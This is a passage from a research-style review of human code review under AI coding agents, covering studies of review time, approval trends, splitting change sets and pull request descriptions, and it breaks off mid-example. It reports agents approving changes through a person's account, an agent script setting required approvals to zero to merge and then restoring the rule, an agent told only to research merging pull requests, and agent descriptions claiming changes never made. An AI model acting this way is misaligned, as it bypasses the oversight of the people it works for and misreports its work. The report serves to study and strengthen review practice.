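Refusals probably explain some of this gap, but extra code can also fail to become finished work because it is unnecessary or waiting in a queue. Pipeline Mag's *Coding Agents Write More Code, but Reviewers Keep Sending It Back* (2026), an AI-generated article, describes a similar gap in a study of more than 500,000 GitHub developers. Autonomous agents raised the developers' commits by 240% but their releases by only 30%. Many GitHub projects have no second person to review changes, so review probably doesn't explain the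 whole gap there.

### Longer reviews and more refusals

A longer review can mean that the reviewer took more care, that the draft needed more repair, or that the change spent longer in a queue. According to Woodruff, the November version partly separates these causes. Pull requests waited 59.9% longer for a reviewer, and active review then took 58.5% longer. The total grew by only 56.1%. If it consisted of just these two parts, it could not have grown less than both, so the three figures must cover somewhat different pull requests or use different averages.

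The active part presumably starts with the reviewer's first recorded action, so it doesn't measure reading time either. If a reviewer comments on Monday and approves the corrected version on Wednesday, those two days are mostly the author's work and the wait for another look. One junior engineer whom Chen and Stratton interviewed needed approval for every change from a senior engineer who could look at the work about once a week. That wait would add days to the review time without making the review more careful.

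Woodruff also reports estimates that labour spent on coding fell by 22.7% and labour spent on review rose by 43.4%. Since lines of code rose by 44%, review labour per line stayed about the same. That is much better than at Meta, where growth figures implied that review time per line fell to one third of its earlier level, if reviewers worked the same hours. The calculation from Woodruff's estimates is rough, because firms may not review every line and the estimates are averages across firms.

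In the August version, the share of pull requests with changes requested also rose by 12 percentage points, from 13%, according to Pipeline Mag. This increase could have happened whether review became a better filter or a worse one. The first row of the table shows the earlier reviewer, who refuses 60% of defective change sets and 5% of sound ones, or 13% of all change sets if 14.5% are defective. The other three rows all give a refusal rate of 25%.

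| What changes | Defective share of submissions | Defective refused | Sound refused | Defective share of approvals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 14.5% | 60% | 5% | 6.7% |
| Drafts get worse | 36.4% | 60% | 5% | 19.4% |
| Reviewers lower their threshold for objecting | 14.5% | 81% | 15% | 3.7% |
| Reviewers add refusals at random | 14.5% | 66% | 18% | 6.7% |

If drafts got worse and reviewers behaved as before, the defective share of approved change sets would nearly triple. If draft quality stayed the same and reviewers objected more readily, that share would fall by almost half. Real outcomes should be better than the table's figures, because authors usually correct a rejected change set and resubmit it.

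Other results make the worst case less likely. In the November version, Woodruff reports that bug reports per developer did not change significantly after adoption, with an estimated slight decrease. If the share of approved changes that were defective had tripled, users and testers would probably have reported more bugs. Still, a count of bug reports misses unnoticed faults and gives a misaligned button the same weight as a leak of customer data. Woodruff also notes that firms that pay to analyse their engineering work may be more disciplined than most.

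For large change sets, the main limitation is that the firms' pull requests hardly grew in size. In both versions, dividing the growth in lines by the growth in pull requests gives an increase of about 6% in lines per pull request. At Meta, by contrast, lines per human-landed diff more than doubled in a year. Chen and Stratton provide good evidence that typical firms kept reviewing ordinary pull requests as their number grew, but little evidence about how anyone reviews 4,000 lines at once.

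The estimates may also give firms a reason to weaken review. Woodruff describes a simulation from the November version in which software output rises by 57.8% by 2031 if review continues at its current pace, and by 341.4% if it speeds up as much as coding. These are model projections, but managers who believe them have a strong incentive to shorten reviews. Company statistics would show the same shorter approval time whether a tool helped the reviewer understand the change faster or the reviewer stopped trying to understand it.

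### Reviewers in public projects

Evidence from public repositories is less reassuring. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) studied 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten agent pull requests in AIDev, the GitHub dataset behind much of the earlier evidence. Between the early and late halves of each person's reviews, the share that were approvals rose from 30.1% to 36.8%. Slightly more than half of the reviewers approved a larger share in the late half, 28% approved a smaller share, and the rest did not change.

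These approval rates are low because many reviews on GitHub are only comments, with no verdict. Among the reviews that gave a verdict, the share requesting changes fell from about 29% in the earliest tenth of reviews to about 12% in the latest tenth. Approvals rose from 27.9% to 42.4% of all reviews over the same span, while requests for changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%.

Reviewers also wrote fewer comments, down from 1.01 per review in the earliest tenth to 0.79 in the latest. Yu and colleagues think reviewers probably got used to agents' work and put in less effort. Part of their evidence is that the reviewers whose approval rates rose most also tended to cut their comments most. But a request for changes nearly always needs an explanation and an approval doesn't, so reviewers who approve more will normally write less even if they read as carefully as before.

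Approvals may instead have risen because agents improved and reviewers noticed. People who reviewed several agents became more approving of Copilot, Codex and Devin by similar amounts, between 8.7 and 9.8 percentage points, which suggests that the reviewers changed rather than any one agent. However, all three agents received updates during the seven months of 2025 that the data cover. Approval rates for people's pull requests in the same repositories fell over that period, so reviewers weren't becoming more lenient about everything. The same pattern would appear if agents' work had improved and people's had not. Yu and colleagues didn't measure code quality, so they couldn't decide between the two explanations.

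Awan (2026), in *Does Working with AI Agents Change How Developers Code, Test, and Review?*, also used AIDev, but to study whether developers change their own habits after they start working with agents. Among 669 developers in 103 repositories, reviews became faster, less detailed and more permissive after adoption. Reviews by 228 developers from repositories without agent activity changed in the same way. Based on this difference-in-differences comparison, Awan attributes the decline to wider trends in software development, not to agents.

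In the same comparison, agents had one large effect, a 76.8% increase in the length of pull request descriptions, and brought small improvements in testing. Longer descriptions may help reviewers, but an agent can produce them easily, so they don't necessarily show that developers took more care.

Awan's result is good evidence against blaming agents for every sign of hasty review, but it doesn't show that review works well. If reviews got worse everywhere, approvals may catch fewer bad changes even where agents aren't used. Developers in the comparison group may also have used coding assistants privately or worked with agents in other repositories. Subtracting their trend would then remove part of the effect Awan was looking for.

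Awan found reviews becoming more permissive even without agents, while Yu and colleagues found approval rates for human pull requests falling. The studies selected different developers and repositories, so both may be right about their samples, but neither trend is safe to apply to public projects in general.

### Approvals without a known decider

All of these studies assume that an approval from a person's account comes from that person. *Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026) shows that this assumption can be wrong even when a repository strictly enforces its rules. Manji is the technical lead of Bashi AI, a London startup that builds loan-analysis software and has a three-person engineering team. The company was preparing for a SOC 2 audit, an outside review of how it protects clients' data, and wanted its repository to provide proof that someone other than the author had approved every change.

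Manji ran many Claude Code sessions in parallel, most of them using Manji's GitHub account. Some sessions wrote code, another reviewed colleagues' pull requests and submitted approvals, and another ran the merges. From October 3, 2026, GitHub blocked any merge into the main branch unless an account other than the author's had approved it and the required tests had passed.

Manji later checked the 263 merges from the next two weeks, excluding those by automated accounts that update software libraries. Every merge had a valid approval and passing tests for the exact version merged. But for 71 of them, or 27%, the only valid approval came from an agent session using Manji's account. At least 57 of these 71 changes also showed signs that an agent had helped write them. GitHub could therefore list two people for a change that one agent wrote and another approved.

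GitHub stores the account that approved a change, the version, the verdict and the time, but not who made the decision. Manji's saved session transcripts contain the approval commands, but they don't reliably show who decided either. Sometimes Manji had decided and the session only passed the decision on, and at other times Manji left the decision to the session. Manji kept no list of which was which. Nobody can therefore establish who decided on the 71 approvals, and it would be wrong to describe them as 71 changes that no person considered.

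The other 192 merges had an approval from an engineer's account, but the engineer may not have read the code for these either. One engineer told Manji that review agents read the diff, ran the tests and drafted the review. The engineer then checked the agents' findings and decided whether to post the review. When asked whether they had read and understood every changed line, the two engineers rated their agreement at 3 and 4 out of 5. They were answering their own manager, so the true figures may be lower.

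The engineers thought their reviews were most useful when they compared a change with something outside the diff. One of them ran a test five times and it failed three times, although the official check had passed. The other gave the example of trying boundary values. An approval based on such a test can be well founded even if the reviewer skipped many lines, but GitHub's records don't show this.

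### Seven merges in 58 seconds

By October 14, Bashi AI's agents had finished a redesign of the product's interface as a stack of eight pull requests, small change sets that each build on the one before. An engineer approved all eight within ten minutes and attached a written review of 459 to 870 characters to each. The reviews are little evidence of attention, because this engineer's review agents draft the text. The ten minutes are also only weak evidence of haste, since the engineer could have examined the changes earlier.

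Two minutes later, an agent ran one command that merged the upper seven pull requests in 58 seconds, starting from the top and merging each into the one below. Each merge changed the contents of the pull request below, so by the time the command reached that one, its approval applied to an older version and the tests had not yet run on the new one. Six of the seven merges went ahead in this state. The tests started about 8 to 11 minutes later, and all passed.

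Bashi AI's rules allowed this because they covered only the main branch and the release branch, not the working branches inside the stack. When the combined change of 1,325 lines in 56 files reached the last step before the main branch, GitHub cancelled the old approval. The engineer approved the combined version about 34 minutes after the agent assembled it, and the tests passed before the merge. Checking only the combined result is reasonable, but it means the final approval has to cover the whole change. Nobody can tell from the record whether the engineer read it as a whole or relied on the eight earlier approvals.

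Two days later, an engineer approved two other agent-built pull requests on the written condition that someone first fix a figure that could wrongly pass as valid. GitHub has no conditional approval, so both counted as ordinary approvals, and the changes were merged into the main branch without the fix. Manji advises putting any condition in a request for changes, which blocks the merge until the reviewer is satisfied.

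### What an auditor could conclude

SOC 2 requires a company to authorise, test and approve its changes in a controlled way. It doesn't require a second person's approval, but Bashi AI had chosen to offer that as its evidence. By mid-October, 43 of the 71 changes had reached customers. Manji expects an auditor to examine changes that reached customers and assume the technical lead personally approved them. The auditor would then accept each approval as proof of a human decision, though nobody can confirm that one was made.

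Manji proposes that the company disclose the agent-submitted approvals and keep a separate record of who was responsible for each decision. Agents must not be able to write that record, or it would be no better evidence than the approval. The company could ensure this by giving agents their own accounts and counting only approvals from a list of people whose accounts no agent can use.

The shared account also let agents change the approval rules. In late September, an agent's script set the number of required approvals to zero, merged one pull request and restored the rule ten seconds later. In August, an agent told to do research and take no action had merged two pull requests. Manji found 45 written corrections to agents' behaviour from a period of less than three weeks, and 35 of them had no enforcement beyond the text itself.

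The case covers one small company over a short period, Manji was both the manager and the researcher, and no auditor has yet examined the records. It can't show how common the practice is. But any company whose agents use people's accounts could have the same problem, and its approval records would look normal.

### Opinions and outages

LeadDev, a publisher for engineering managers, surveyed 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe, and the results give some idea of how developers see their own reviews (Kerner, 2026, *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code*). CodeRabbit, which sells automated code review, sponsored the survey and benefits if readers conclude that people can't keep up.

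In the survey, 82% said developers still manually review most or all AI-generated code before merging it. But 58% said they understand the intent of such code but not every detail, and 11% mostly check that it runs and passes tests. Only 26% were very confident that they understand AI-generated changes as thoroughly as human-written ones. Many people who say they review the code therefore seem to mean something less than reading it closely. Respondents also disagreed with the Jellyfish data about size, since 67% said pull requests had grown. They may work at different kinds of companies from those in the Jellyfish data, or remember the few very large pull requests better than the many ordinary ones.

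Clear cases of harm would be stronger evidence than opinions, but it is hard to find a well-documented outage traced to an agent-written change that a person approved. One of the 21 people Chen and Stratton interviewed mentioned outages caused by AI-generated commits, after which the company required a senior engineer to approve AI-generated code. It is unclear whether anyone had reviewed those commits.

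The lack of documented cases is weak evidence that approvals work. Public reports on outages often leave out who or what wrote the faulty line and how long the reviewer looked at it. In the LeadDev survey, only 22% said their organisations track defects that reach customers, and 24% said their organisations track no review measures. A documented case would not prove rubber-stamping either. The reviewer described earlier, who stops 60% of defective change sets, still approves the other 40%, and one of those could cause an outage.

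### How the findings fit together

The findings conflict most clearly on refusals, which nearly doubled after firms adopted agents but became much rarer as individual reviewers in public projects gained experience. Both could happen at the same company. Reviewers may send back many changes when agents arrive, then object less over the following months as they get used to the agents or as the changes improve. An average over the whole period after adoption would hide the later decline. Comparing reviewers' first and twelfth months with agents in Chen and Stratton's data could test this.

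Company averages can also hide careless individuals. If four fifths of reviewers request changes on 30% of pull requests and the remaining fifth on 5%, the average is 25%, the level in the August data. This evidence makes a general collapse of review unlikely, but it is compatible with a minority of reviewers approving almost everything. Agents' work could even go mainly to those reviewers, because a developer in a hurry will choose a colleague who approves quickly.

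Studies of reviewers' behaviour in public projects have a selection problem, because they leave out pull requests that no human reviewed. Manji cites Duma and colleagues, who found that most of the AI-generated pull requests they studied received no human review.

At a company like Bashi AI, the agents' approvals would make the review statistics look better. A review that an agent prepared and submitted from the technical lead's account would count as a comment and an approval by a person, and the agent's preparation time would count as review time. Nothing indicates that this was common among the firms in the Jellyfish data, but as agents submit more reviews through people's accounts, longer, more detailed reviews become weaker evidence that people are reading the code.

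## Limiting and splitting change sets

Approvals of long change sets are hard to trust, so a team can try to make change sets shorter. A size cap sets a maximum, such as 400 changed lines, and the author has to cut down anything longer. A split divides a change set into independent parts, which the team can review and merge in any order. If the parts depend on each other, the author can arrange them as a stack, in which each change set builds on the one below it and the team merges from the bottom up.

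A cap is the easiest of the three to enforce, but it doesn't tell the author where to split the change. *Open Source Project LLVM Says Yes to AI-Generated Code* (Rudra, 2026) describes an early draft of a policy on AI-assisted work for LLVM, a widely used compiler toolkit. The draft limited newcomers to 150 lines of non-test code. The final policy has no line limit. Line counts are a poor guide to risk, and the evidence for any particular threshold is weak, so a cap is more useful as a reason to ask for a split than as a measure of safety.

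### Small changes at Google

Google is the best-documented example of a company that reviews small changes. In *Modern Code Review* (2018), Sadowski, Söderberg and colleagues analysed the logs of 9 million reviewed changes at Google, interviewed 12 people and surveyed 44. The median change affected 24 lines, and the median review took less than four hours. Fewer than a quarter of changes had more than one reviewer.

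The median Google change, at 24 lines, takes about five minutes to read at 300 lines an hour. Google's developers also had little to review in total. They submitted about three changes a week each, and the median developer reviewed four. A 4,000-line change set from an agent is as long as 167 median Google changes, and would take that developer roughly 42 weeks to review at the same pace. Splitting it into 24-line pieces would match the size of Google's changes without reducing the total amount to review. The study also had no comparison group, so it doesn't show that small changes made the reviews good.

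### How a tool finds the parts

Authors can split their own work, but researchers have also tried to automate this. Barnett, Bird and colleagues (2015), in *Helping Developers Help Themselves*, built a tool at Microsoft called ClusterChanges. It starts with the separate blocks of changed lines in a diff. It then looks for definitions, where the code introduces a type, field or method, and for uses, where other code refers to one. The tool links two blocks if any of these conditions holds:

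- Both are inside the same method.
- One changes a definition and the other changes a use of it.
- Both change uses of the same element, and its definition is in the changed files but is itself unchanged.

Finally, it groups blocks that are linked directly or through other blocks. If block A is linked to B and B to C, all three go into one group.

For example, an agent working on the online shop changes the method that checks whether a discount code has expired. It also changes two lines in the checkout method, one of which calls this check, and a color in the newsletter. The first condition links the two checkout edits, and the second links the check to the line that calls it. Nothing links the newsletter edit to the others, so it becomes a separate part.

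Barnett and colleagues ran the tool on 1,000 randomly chosen change sets from the development of Microsoft Office 2013. Nearly 42% contained at least two groups of changes that each extended beyond a single method or block. Some of these groups belonged together, such as the same log message added to many unrelated methods, so the share that people would want to split is probably lower. Of 20 developers who were shown how the tool had divided their own change sets, 16 agreed with the result. Freire (2016) repeated the study on 1,000 open-source pull requests in Java and found that they could also be large and contain several independent changes.

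In *Partitioning Composite Code Changes to Facilitate Code Review*, Tao and Kim (2015) also linked lines that depend on each other. In addition, they grouped all formatting-only edits into one part and linked edits that follow a similar pattern, such as five return statements that all gain the same function call. Their tool puts changed lines in the same part if they are linked directly or through other changed lines.

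Of 453 changes from four open-source projects, 78 (17%) dealt with more than one issue. Three people agreed on how to split these 78, and the tool produced exactly the same split for 54 (69%). That rate doesn't measure how often the tool would split a change that should stay whole, which can happen when, for example, two new methods serve the same purpose but have dissimilar names.

One of the splits isolated a real bug in the build tool Ant. A developer had renamed a method's parameter but not updated the line that used it, so the method no longer changed the setting it was meant to. The tests passed, and the developer fixed the mistake in a later revision. Tao and Kim think a reviewer would have spotted it more easily if that part of the change had been presented separately.

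### Splitting by purpose

Closely connected code can still serve different purposes. *Atomizer* (2026) gives the example of a commit that corrected a type in one place and a call to the wrong function in another. Older tools grouped the two fixes because the code was linked, even though the reasons for them differed. Atomizer uses language models to infer the purpose of each edit before grouping. ColaUntangle, the system in *LLM-Driven Collaborative Model for Untangling Commits via Explicit and Implicit Dependency Reasoning* (2025), has several specialised agents consult each other and explain their groupings.

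To test a tool that splits change sets, researchers usually combine several commits and measure how well the tool recovers the originals. Jiang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Runnable Commit Untangling for Coding Agents*, point out that this method doesn't check whether the program still runs after each part is applied. In their example, one edit replaces an entry in a list of storage systems and another makes the new entry the default. If a team merges either edit alone, the program fails when it loads.

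The RucTangle paper compares five methods for splitting patches, using 131 patches written by a Claude Opus 4.6 agent, with a median of seven files and 350 added lines. For four of the methods, including a version of Atomizer, between 20.6% and 37.4% of the resulting sequences contained at least one version of the code whose tests would not load. The fifth method, RucTangle, checks every version and reorders, regroups or merges parts until the tests load for all of them. It succeeded on all 131 patches, with a median of eight parts, though this is partly because it was designed to pass this check.

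These results can't be compared with Tao and Kim's 69%, which measured agreement with people. Jiang and colleagues tested whether the splits helped agents repair bugs, but not whether they helped human reviewers. RucTangle's splits raised the success rate from 26.9% to 31.3% for one model and from 30.8% to 36.0% for another. Some of the gain may have come from an automatic search that showed the agents which part had probably introduced the bug. Two of the six models did not improve.

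### What splitting did for human reviewers

Tao and Kim had 18 computer science students answer questions about 12 small changes, averaging 38 lines. Each student saw half of the changes as a list of files and half as a list of parts. They scored an average of 7.94 with files and 9.40 with parts, a statistically significant difference. They took longer with parts (40.6 minutes, compared with 35.9 for files), but that gap could be chance. The study used only changes that the researchers' tool had split correctly, so it didn't test the effect of bad splits.

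In *The effects of change decomposition on code review*, di Biase, Bruntink and colleagues (2019) tested whether reviewers find more defects when a change is split by purpose. The 28 participants were 12 professional developers, 6 doctoral students and 10 master's students. They first added three features to a small Java game to learn its code. They then reviewed a change of about 100 lines in seven files, in which the researchers had planted three defects. The change gave one of the game's enemies new behavior and moved a method shared by all the enemies into a common parent class. Half of the participants, chosen at random, reviewed it as one pull request, and the other half reviewed it as two, one for each purpose.

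| Result for 14 reviewers in each group | One pull request | Two pull requests | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted defects found, of 42 possible | 20 | 17 | No |
| False alarms | 6 | 1 | Yes |
| Suggested improvements | 7 | 19 | No |
| Average review time | 14.2 minutes | 13.4 minutes | No |

Splitting did not help reviewers find more defects. It also made no measurable difference to how long they took or how well they understood the purpose of the change, although reviewers of the split version rated its structure more highly. The one significant benefit was fewer false alarms, but there were only seven false alarms in total, and the researchers did not correct for running several tests.

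Screen recordings suggest a reason for the difference. Reviewers with two pull requests more often opened related files to see how the changed code fitted in. They also took longer to find a second defect after the first, averaging 388 seconds compared with 263, which di Biase and colleagues attribute to switching between pull requests. But only six people in each group found a second defect, and this difference wasn't significant either.

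With 14 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect in either direction. A change of 100 lines is also short enough to review in one sitting, so splitting had little to improve. No comparable experiment seems to have tested splitting on changes of thousands of lines.

### Why smaller parts might still help

Splitting a change set doesn't reduce the amount of code to review. At 300 lines an hour, 3,000 lines take ten hours to read, whether they arrive in one part or forty. Reviewers also need some time to orient themselves in each part. If that takes five minutes, four parts add 20 minutes, while 125 parts of 24 lines add more than ten hours, doubling the total review time.

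However, reviewers may be more willing to do all of that reading if it comes in parts. In the experiment by Baum and colleagues, people spent 8.5 minutes on 31 lines but only 24 minutes on 490. At 8.5 minutes for each of 16 parts of about 31 lines, they would have spent 136 minutes on the same amount of code. This calculation is optimistic, because a reviewer with 16 requests in the queue may rush through all of them.

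Splitting a change set also lets a team send each part to someone who understands it, and revert one part without losing the others. Each approval is more informative because it covers fewer lines. Authors who have to explain why an edit belongs in a part may notice edits that don't fit in any of them, which is useful when an agent has done more than the task required.

### A 3,000-line change set in four parts

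A developer asks an agent to add expiry dates to a shop's discount codes. The agent decides that the old code's term "voucher" is confusing and replaces it everywhere. The resulting change set has 3,000 changed lines, and the developer asks the agent to split it into four parts.

| Part | Lines | What the reviewer has to check | Reading time at 300 lines an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rename | 2,000 | Only the name has changed, and no outside system needs the old one | 6 hours 40 minutes |
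| Database change | 50 | It works on the existing codes, doesn't interrupt sales, and someone can undo it | 10 minutes |
| New logic | 350 | The shop rejects expired codes and accepts all the others | 1 hour 10 minutes |
| Tests | 600 | They would fail if the logic were wrong | 2 hours |

Separating the rename saves the most time. A reviewer can use a tool to repeat the rename on the old code and compare the result with the agent's version, and any difference needs an explanation. This check takes minutes and leaves 3 hours 20 minutes of reading. It is better than reading the rename, and much easier when no other edits are mixed in.

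Now suppose the database change adds an expiry date field to every code and leaves it empty for the 5,000 existing codes to mean that they never expire. The new logic assumes that every code has a date and accepts only codes whose date is in the future. Each change is sensible under its own assumption, but together they make the shop reject all 5,000 existing codes. The tests pass because they only use new codes with dates.

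A reviewer can find this defect only by reading the database change and the new logic together. Splitting can make that less likely, because a database specialist may approve one part and a checkout developer the other. A tool like ClusterChanges might present the two parts as unrelated, since it looks for types, fields and methods, which a database script may not contain. Someone should also read these 400 lines together, or run the new logic on a copy of the real codes. Having a second person read them adds 80 minutes to the total.

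### Reviewing a stack

The four parts form a stack because the later ones use the new name and the logic needs the new database field. Until recently, developers on GitHub needed extra tools or careful manual work to maintain a stack. GitHub's *Stacked pull requests are now in public preview* (2026) announced built-in support. A reviewer who opens one pull request sees the diff for that layer alone and a map of the whole stack. Several people can review different layers at once, and coding agents can create stacks.

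According to GitHub's *Stacked pull requests*, a layer can merge only if it and every layer below it have the required approvals and passing checks. GitHub applies the rules of the branch at the bottom of the stack, usually the main branch, to every layer. This should close a gap like the one at Bashi AI, whose rules didn't cover the branches between layers. But GitHub can't detect whether anyone has considered how the layers work together. One click can merge a whole stack in which every layer has an approval but no single reviewer has read two adjacent layers.

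Stacks also take work to maintain. If a reviewer of the database change asks for a different field, the agent may have to revise the logic and tests above it, and people who have already approved those layers need to review them again. The preview announcement quotes the technology chief of TED, the conference organisation, who says stacks make reviews more accurate as well as faster, but it gives no measurements.

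### Fewer change sets at once

Splitting can't help if more work arrives than people can read. CNCF's *Sustaining open source in the age of generative AI* (2026) describes 20 pull requests reaching the Kyverno project in 15 minutes. One maintainer said this was discouraging even before anyone had looked at the code. According to GitHub's *How pull request limits are cutting down the noise*, developers merged about 25 million pull requests across GitHub in January 2023 and now merge more than 90 million a month.

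In June 2026, GitHub began letting projects limit how many pull requests an outside contributor can have open at once. Pull requests that an agent opens for the contributor count towards the limit, but drafts don't. Maintainers can exempt people they trust. WooCommerce, which makes software for online shops, set the limit at three. It later counted drafts too, after some contributors opened several to get around the limit.

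A limit on how many pull requests a contributor can have open ties the rate of submission to the speed of review. If the limit is *c* and the project takes an average of *W* days to decide on each pull request, the contributor can submit at most *c*/*W* a day over the long run. With a limit of three and ten days per decision, that is about nine a month. When reviewers fall behind, *W* rises and the contributor can submit fewer pull requests, without anyone changing the limit.

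WooCommerce's limit counts pull requests rather than lines, so it encourages contributors to combine changes. A contributor who would exceed the limit by splitting 3,000 lines into four pull requests can stay within it by submitting them as one. A project that wants small change sets could count a group of related ones as a single submission. The limit also doesn't apply to people with write access to the repository, so it does little for a company whose own developers run the agents.

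### Rules that make the contributor read first

LLVM lets contributors use any tool, but they must read and review everything a language model writes before asking anyone else to review it, and be able to answer questions about it. Agents may not post to the project without a person's approval. If a pull request seems to break these rules, a maintainer can use a standard reply to ask the contributor to justify it. If the contributor doesn't improve the pull request enough, moderators can lock the discussion.

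Many projects have similar rules. In *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]*, Hora, Robbes and Zacchiroli (2026) classified 281 AI policies, mostly from the 2,000 most popular projects on GitHub. Of these policies, 83.3% permit or encourage AI for code contributions and 14.9% forbid it. About two thirds (67.3%) require a high level of human involvement, such as reviewing, understanding or testing the code, and 48.8% require contributors to disclose that they used AI.

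The game engine project Godot (2026) is stricter. It is banning substantial AI-written code, and people with three or fewer merged pull requests will need permission to add features. One reason it gives is that volunteers put up with tedious reviews because they are teaching someone who may become a maintainer, and they lose that reward if the contributor just passes their comments to a machine.

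For large change sets, the main benefit of these rules is that someone who knows what the task was reads the changes. When a developer submits an agent's work without reading it, the reviewer is the first person to look at it and may wrongly assume that the developer already has.

### Reviewer attention as a shared resource

*AI Slop and the Software Commons* (Baltes, Cheong and Treude, 2026) explains the problem using Garrett Hardin's "tragedy of the commons", in which each herder gets the full benefit of adding an animal to a shared pasture but bears only a small part of the damage from overgrazing, so the herders together ruin it. Baltes and colleagues argue that contributors treat reviewers' time the same way, because they gain from each submission while other people do the checking.

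LLVM's policy turns this into a rule of thumb: the project should gain more from a contribution than it spends on reviewing it. If *p* is the chance that the project can use the contribution, *V* its value when it can, and *R* the cost of review, then the rule is

*p·V* > *R*.

Suppose an agent's pull request takes two hours to review and has a 20% chance of being useful, in which case it saves the maintainers five hours. The maintainers would then spend two hours reviewing it to save an average of one, so they would be better off without it. But if the contributor spent only ten minutes on it, they still have a reason to submit it as long as they value a merged pull request at more than 50 minutes of their own time.

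The comparison with a pasture is imperfect because maintainers can refuse to review. Their time is open to everyone only as long as the project promises to look at every submission. LLVM's maintainers used to do this because a submission showed that someone might become a long-term contributor, but a submission that takes ten minutes to produce is much weaker evidence of that. In a company, reviewers can't easily refuse, but the employer pays for both the writing and the reviewing, so managers could correct the imbalance by giving people time and credit for reviews. Baltes and colleagues describe some managers who instead reward the number of pull requests.

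They base their own proposals on the work of the political scientist Elinor Ostrom, who studied communities that avoided Hardin's outcome by making and enforcing their own rules. A project would decide together what evidence each contribution needs, with more for riskier changes. For a bug fix, the evidence could be a test that fails on the old code and passes on the new. Reviewers could ask the contributor to explain any part they don't understand, and people who repeatedly broke the rules would be allowed fewer open pull requests.

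### Cost and enforcement

One objection is that such rules slow down useful work. A contributor who has to read 3,000 lines at 300 an hour before submitting them needs ten hours, which may cancel out much of the time the agent saved. Finding one serious defect, which takes about 267 hours of reading in the earlier example, also takes longer as agents improve. Hora and colleagues add that bans and restrictions on newcomers may drive away good contributors, and that nobody knows whether projects can sustain these measures.

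The rules are also hard to enforce. A maintainer can't see whether someone read the code, and an agent can write the explanation as well as the change. *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (2026) examined pull requests that maintainers had dismissed as AI slop and found that contributors had marked only 0.4% of them as AI-generated. Many of the maintainers' reasons were subjective, such as a change seeming pointless or looking like AI. Baltes and colleagues accept that nobody can verify the use of AI, so they would require the same evidence from everyone. This is more practical than relying on a contributor's claim to have read the code, because a reviewer can run a test.

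Even imperfect rules may change behavior. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites a study in which projects that adopted explicit AI policies had more disclosure and richer discussion in reviews. This is only an association, and projects that write policies may already have had more engaged maintainers.

Rules against careless work also do little about good work that arrives in large amounts. Baltes and colleagues report that the maintainer of curl, a widely used data-transfer tool, closed its paid bug-reporting program in January 2026 because of a flood of unfounded AI-generated reports. By October, these had largely disappeared, but accurate AI-assisted reports kept arriving in high volume, and someone still had to read them, though they were often repetitive and hundreds of lines long.

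## Summaries, reading order and explanations

Teams can't always reduce the amount of work that arrives for review, but they can try to help reviewers find more defects in the time they have by describing the change set, suggesting where to look or supplying evidence that the code works. Researchers have rarely measured whether such help raises the detection rate. They have more often measured how many change sets projects accept or how much reviewers discuss them.

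### Written descriptions

The most common aid is the description that accompanies a pull request. *The Value of Effective Pull Request Description* (Pirouzkhah, Wurzel Gonçalves and Bacchelli, 2026) collected advice from 22 guides. The guides recommended eight elements: the purpose of the change, the reason for it, an explanation of the code, links to related issues, the kind of feedback wanted, an order for reading the files, an explanation of the tests, and screenshots. The study used a language model to look for six of these in about 80,000 pull requests from 156 projects. The data end in 2019, before coding agents.

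Most elements of a pull request description had little or no link with what happened in review. The main exception was stating the kind of feedback wanted, which only 16% of descriptions did. Pull requests with such a statement took longer, got more comments, and had 64 to 72% higher odds of being merged. If projects otherwise merged 80% of pull requests, 72% higher odds would raise that to 87%.

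A request such as "please check the expiry rule" may focus the reviewer, but authors who write such requests may also be more engaged in general. The study also didn't measure defects found, so a description that persuaded a reviewer to accept faulty code would look like a success in these data.

Reviewers report spending less of their time on pull request descriptions when an agent wrote the code. In *Plausible Is Not Enough*, Rahman and colleagues asked practitioners to rank eight review activities from most to least time-consuming. Working out the purpose from the description had an average rank of 2.98 for human pull requests and 4.01 for AI ones, while running the code moved up by about one place.

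### How often descriptions and code disagree

Descriptions can also be wrong. Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, scored how well the description matched the code in 23,247 agent pull requests from AIDev. The score is

*s* = 0.3·*s*ₛ + 0.4·*s*_f + 0.3·*s*ₜ.

Here *s*ₛ measures whether the description's length suits the amount of changed code, *s*_f whether the agent changed the kinds of files it mentions, and *s*ₜ whether its wording suits the type of task. Each runs from 0 to 1, and a total below 0.61 counts as a serious mismatch. If a description mentions new tests but the agent changed no test files, and *s*_f falls to 0 as a result, the total can't exceed 0.60.

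By this measure, 406 pull requests (1.7%) had a serious mismatch. The researchers checked the score against their own reading of 600 pull requests. Of the pull requests it flagged, 74% had real mismatches, and it caught 55% of all the real mismatches. Adjusting for both errors gives about 550 pull requests, or 2.4%. This estimate is rough because the researchers chose the 600 to cover every agent, task type and range of scores, not to represent the whole collection.

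They also sorted 432 partly or wholly mismatched pull requests by type of mismatch. In 45.4% of them, the description claimed changes that the agent hadn't made. Another 22.0% left out significant changes, and 18.8% contained placeholder or boilerplate text. Omissions are probably the most dangerous for a reviewer, who can notice that a claimed change is missing but has no prompt to look for one the description leaves out.

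Projects accepted 28.3% of the 406 seriously mismatched pull requests and 80.0% of the others. Much of this gap comes from GitHub Copilot, which wrote 234 of the mismatched pull requests, only 8 of which were merged. Without Copilot, the acceptance rates are 62% and a little over 82%, so the gap shrinks from 52 percentage points to about 20. Gong and colleagues advise reviewers to watch for empty diffs and phrases like "I'm starting to work on it". Some of the mismatched pull requests may therefore have been unfinished rather than misleading, and projects would have closed them regardless of their descriptions. Mismatch was still associated with lower acceptance after the researchers controlled for the agent, the task and the size of the change.

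Other studies also suggest that gross mismatches are uncommon. *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (2026) found that agents' descriptions were consistently close in meaning to their diffs. In *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment*, Pham and Ghaleb (2026) report that agents described individual commits slightly better than people did (median similarity 0.72 versus 0.68) and whole pull requests slightly worse (0.86 versus 0.88). But the pull request scores compare the description with the commit messages, so an agent that made the same mistake in both would score well.

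Even a perfect match between description and code doesn't show that either is right. For example, the agent that misread "valid until March 31" would have made the same mistake in its description.

### A true summary that hides a changed permission check

A summary can also mislead even when every sentence in it is true. Suppose the online shop has an order page for support staff and an invoice page for finance staff. The invoice page shows customers' bank details. A developer asks an agent to let support staff search for orders by discount code. The agent submits this summary: "Adds order search by discount code. The order and invoice pages now share one permission check. All tests pass."

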